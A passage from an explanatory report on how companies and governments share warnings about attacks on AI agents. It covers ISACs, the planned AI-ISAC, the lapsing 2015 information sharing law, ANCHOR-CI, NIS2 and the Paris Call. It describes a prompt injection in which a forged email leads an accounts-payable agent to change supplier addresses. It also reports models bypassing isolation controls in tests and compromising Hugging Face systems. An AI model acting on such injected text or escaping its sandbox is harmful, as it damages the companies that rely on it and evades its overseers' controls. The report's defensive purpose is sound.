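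Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is also outside the agreement because it is not one of the Forum's six members. The agreement therefore gave it no claim to a warning about an incident in July 2026. OpenAI said that its models had bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face separately said that an intrusion by an autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, as EconoTimes reported.

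### Sector centers and the planned AI-ISAC

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a membership organization through which firms share threat intelligence. Most serve one sector, such as finance, water or health care. A manufacturer could send a report containing a detection rule to its sector's center, whose analysts can remove the company's name and forward the warning to other members. A furniture maker that belongs to the same center could have the rule within a day, but one that doesn't belong may get nothing.

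Centers can also pass warnings to each other through the National Council of ISACs. This matters for agents because a hospital and a furniture maker may use the same model and mail tool. Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* reports that the council was considering a cross-sector working group on AI. The group would discuss how the centers can use AI responsibly, so it might not help members whose agents are under attack.

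The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, NIST's AI center and the White House cyber director's office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

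The center still doesn't appear to exist as of early December 2026. The latest detailed public account is from February, when CISA official Nick Andersen called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date (Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*). He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do. A separate, private body also uses the name AI-ISAC, so a company invited to join "the AI-ISAC" should check who sent the invitation and what legal protection its reports would have.

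The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government doesn't need a new center for AI threats. It points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Existing centers already have trusted ways to exchange sensitive information with the government, and they know how a threat affects their own sector. The IT-ISAC also has its own forums for AI threats. It adds that nothing prevents the government from sharing any AI threat intelligence it has now.

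A new center would compete with the IT-ISAC, which gives the IT-ISAC a reason to oppose one, but the argument for relying on existing centers is reasonable when attackers use AI. An AI-written phishing email still arrives by email, so a bank's existing center can warn about it. The argument is weaker when the agent is the target, because the model's developer holds part of the evidence and a center for manufacturers has no particular reason to include that developer. The government could address this by bringing developers into existing centers. Meserole also prefers to strengthen existing channels, because trusted relationships take time to build.

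### Sending the report to the government

The manufacturer could instead send its report to CISA, following the collaboration playbook. CISA can warn companies in any sector, including those that belong to no ISAC. But cuts to the agency have made this route less reliable. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said that staff losses and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, also reported seeing fewer alerts from CISA and blamed reduced staff and money.

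The White House's coordination group for AI developers and essential services is meant to keep members from duplicating each other's work on software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found. According to Claims Journal, President Trump's June order assigned the Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and the cyber director's office to create it. A bank could use the group to learn about a flaw in its payment software. The forged email isn't an obvious fit for the group because it exploited an agent's permissions.

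The White House's AI task force has a subcommittee for incident reporting and response, and its November meeting also covered how critical infrastructure operators could disclose attacks without fearing legal consequences. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) notes that these were only discussions. No new rule specifies who must report, what triggers a report or when it is due.

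### What the 2015 law protects

The main legal protection for companies that share threat information in the US is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It is often called "CISA 2015", though it has nothing to do with the founding of the agency CISA, which Congress created three years later. The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other or with the federal government, and gives them several protections if they follow its rules:

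- **Liability.** Nobody can sue the manufacturer for sharing an indicator properly. When a company shares with the government, this protection generally requires it to use the Department of Homeland Security's process, with a few exceptions.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors who exchange information can face accusations of collusion. Under the Act, exchanging indicators for cybersecurity purposes doesn't violate antitrust law.
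- **Disclosure.** A journalist or competitor can't obtain the information from the government through a public records request. Sharing it with the government also doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
- **Regulation.** Agencies generally can't use what a company shares to punish it for otherwise lawful activity.

Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* gives a similar summary. The Act protects a firm from liability for sharing information about an incident, but not from liability for the incident itself. A supplier that loses money because its address was wrong can still sue the manufacturer for poor security.

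These protections don't cover everything a company might want to say. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify certain things, including a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or defeating a security control, and the harm from an incident. Congress wrote this definition years before companies used language-model agents, and no court appears to have decided how it applies to them. A plausible reading would be:

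| What the manufacturer wants to share | Is it a cyber threat indicator? |
|---|---|
| The hostile text from the forged email | Probably, because it shows a method of attack |
| The fact that one token could edit every supplier's address | Probably, because it describes a vulnerability |
| Log entries for the 60 false addresses | Probably, because they show the harm |
| The agent's complete log for that day | Only the parts needed to describe the attack |
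| The log of an agent that split an invoice without any attacker | Doubtful, since nobody may have threatened a computer system |

A prompt can therefore count, but not every prompt does. The Act excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms of use. A user who gets a chatbot to write something forbidden may have done only that, so it is less certain that the Act protects developers who exchange jailbreaks. This may be one reason Meserole told Congress that the industry needs clear guidance on what it can share under antitrust and export control law.

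Sharing complete agent logs is risky for two other reasons. The company has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, such as the names of clerks who weren't involved. The Act also doesn't permit competitors to exchange prices or customer lists, and the accounts-payable agent's context contains many suppliers' prices. The edited report from the previous section avoids both problems.

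Daniel thinks there is a good argument for applying the existing definitions to much of what companies need to share about AI. Daniel would still like Congress to update them, for example to mention distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission.

### Six days before the law expires

The Act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it again. Its recent history has been unstable:

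1. On September 30, 2025, the Act reached the end of its original ten-year term and lapsed.
2. On November 12, Congress renewed it until January 30, 2026.
3. It then lapsed again for several days, until Congress extended it through September 2026.
4. On September 2, 2026, a new law moved the expiry date to December 11.

The first three dates come from *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest extension was part of a short-term government funding package.

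A longer renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked it. Paul wants to add a provision banning the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The Senate's draft of that bill didn't include an extension to match the House's, according to The Record. The decision may fall to the new Congress in January.

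The manufacturer's protection under the Act could depend on when it shares the report. Under the Act's terms, the protections continue to apply to information shared before it expires. A report sent on December 10 would stay protected, but one sent on December 12 might not be. Congress could make a later renewal retroactive, as one Senate bill proposed after the 2025 lapse, but the manufacturer can't count on that.

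Sharing doesn't seem to have collapsed during the 2025 lapse, though some experts had warned that it would. Andersen said at the time that it was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). A year later, Daniel hadn't seen "too much change" either, but suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Both run or help run sharing programs and may hear mostly from companies that stayed in them. If Daniel is right, the lapse matters most for companies like the manufacturer, which has never sent such a report and whose lawyer has no past practice to rely on.

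### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 Act protects the exchange of indicators, but companies and officials also need to discuss what to do about them. For example, CISA might want to ask 20 companies and three model developers whether everyone should stop using a certain mail tool, which goes well beyond exchanging an address or a piece of hostile text.

From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) provided a protected setting for such discussions. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their records. CIPAC was exempt, so companies could describe their weaknesses without attackers or competitors listening. The Trump administration ended CIPAC in 2025.

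Andersen argued in February 2026 that CIPAC had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity, and that its replacement would let CISA set up groups on particular topics and include companies that had no clear place before. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* described similar plans for broader discussions. This could help with agent security, since a model developer or the maker of a mail tool doesn't fit neatly into a sector such as water or energy.

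The main objection, raised in February by the national security think tank FDD (2026), is that the government hadn't confirmed whether CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR, would give companies the same legal protection. Without that assurance, companies might attend meetings but say little. The Department of Homeland Security didn't launch the program, as ANCHOR-CI, until July, so FDD's objection doesn't establish that the final version lacks the protection. But Bob Kolasky, a former senior CISA official, told CyberScoop in August that it was still an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on CIPAC. The manufacturer should get a written answer about confidentiality before it describes its agent's weaknesses at a meeting.

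### Europe's rules and the Paris Call

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers both information sharing and incident reporting for companies in sectors such as energy, transport, health and some kinds of manufacturing. Member states must ensure that these companies can voluntarily exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities, attackers' methods and near-misses. The companies must also report significant incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

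The EU's list fits agents better in one respect, because it includes near-misses. A company could share that its payment system rejected an agent's attempt to split an invoice, whereas the US definition depends on there being a cybersecurity threat. But the directive has no antitrust exemption like the one in the US law, and companies must also comply with EU privacy law when they share logs. A European furniture maker may therefore be less certain about what it can safely tell a competitor.

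The most recent international promise, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), covers alerts about AI itself. France released it on November 9. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). President Macron had said that participants in talks in Paris wanted such alerts to be shared faster, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

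Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) rightly states that advanced models cross borders and that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. But the US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it. As members of the Frontier Model Forum, Google and Meta can still exchange warnings with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, although many companies build agents on Chinese models.

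CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complains that the Paris Call is hard to enforce. It sets no deadlines, so a signatory could send an alert months after an incident and still claim to have kept its promise. The Call may also do little for downstream companies. If OpenAI warns the French government about a hijacking technique, someone still has to pass the warning on to a business such as a furniture maker.

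### Who pays for a warning

A company bears most of the cost of its own report, while other companies get most of the benefit. Suppose that 50 companies belong to a sharing group, and that preparing a report and having a lawyer approve it costs $20,000. Each report saves each of the other 49 companies an average of $2,000, by preventing some attacks and shortening others. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

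| What the companies do | Result for one company |
|---|---|
| All 50 send a report | Gains 49 × $2,000 = $98,000, pays $20,000, and ends up $78,000 ahead |
| The other 49 send a report and this one doesn't | Gains $98,000 and pays nothing |
| Nobody sends a report | Gains nothing |

Every company is better off if all of them share than if none do, but each does best by staying silent while the others share. Legal risk strengthens the incentive to stay silent. If a report has an expected cost of $20,000, adding a 1% chance of a $3 million lawsuit raises that to $50,000, while the benefit to the group stays the same. Legal protection is useful mainly because it removes part of this cost.

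The calculation leaves out what the sender can gain. Another company might reply with a second address the same attacker uses, or the model's developer might fix the weakness the report describes. A group can also make contributions a condition of membership, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does, but companies may then send worthless reports to meet the requirement. Denise Anderson, who leads Health-ISAC, says that people "have to see the value" in what others share.

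Small groups have an advantage because a member that never contributes is easier to notice. The Forum's six members all develop advanced models, so each is likely to have something the others want. But they are competitors, and a developer that admits a serious weakness could lose customers. The members of a group of 5,000 manufacturers would compete less over AI, but most of them could stay silent without anybody noticing.

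Some developers also publish their own failures. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, including unauthorized actions. It covers cases that caused no harm and don't form a pattern. The reports are public, so they reach companies outside private sharing agreements. Campus Technology points out, though, that a single report doesn't show how often a model fails, and that a product with no reports isn't necessarily safe. A buyer who compares two developers by counting their published incidents might choose the one that hides more.

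### Has sharing prevented harm?

There is some evidence from ordinary cybersecurity that sharing helps. After the Chinese hacking campaign Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications networks, companies worked with the FBI and other agencies. According to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, this collaboration contained the attackers within the US and allowed the government to share information with 80 other countries. The FBI has also praised the collaboration, but it took part in it, and Wiley uses the case to argue for renewing the 2015 Act. Nobody can observe how far the attackers would have got without the collaboration.

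There appears to be no public case in which one company's warning, passed through any of these channels, stopped an attack on another company's AI agent. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since the Forum's exchanges are confidential and an ISAC's members may not want to reveal that they were targets. Companies may also have shared little useful information about agents so far.

The best-documented AI case is the Claude Code espionage campaign of 2025, in which the model did 80% to 90% of the work. CNAS (2026), another think tank, discusses the campaign and reasonably concludes that AI companies and the government need to share information. But the campaign isn't evidence that sharing helps detect attacks, because Anthropic found it through its own monitoring, without relying on a warning from anyone else.

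Reporting a flaw to the product's vendor has a better public record. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the researchers disclosed it, and ClawHub deleted five malicious skills after Unit 42 reported them. In both cases, one company could remove the danger for many users at once. The furniture manufacturer should therefore contact the vendors of its model and mail tool first, then send the detection rule to its ISAC and CISA, though the vendors can't fix a permission that the manufacturer chose for its own agent.

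Sharing groups could produce better evidence without revealing their members' names. Suppose an ISAC sends 200 companies the rule that blocks address changes with no matching request, and asks them to report back after 90 days. If four companies say the rule stopped a false change, the ISAC could publish that number. It should also publish how many companies installed the rule and how many real changes it blocked by mistake, because a rule that stops four false changes and 4,000 real ones might not be worth keeping.
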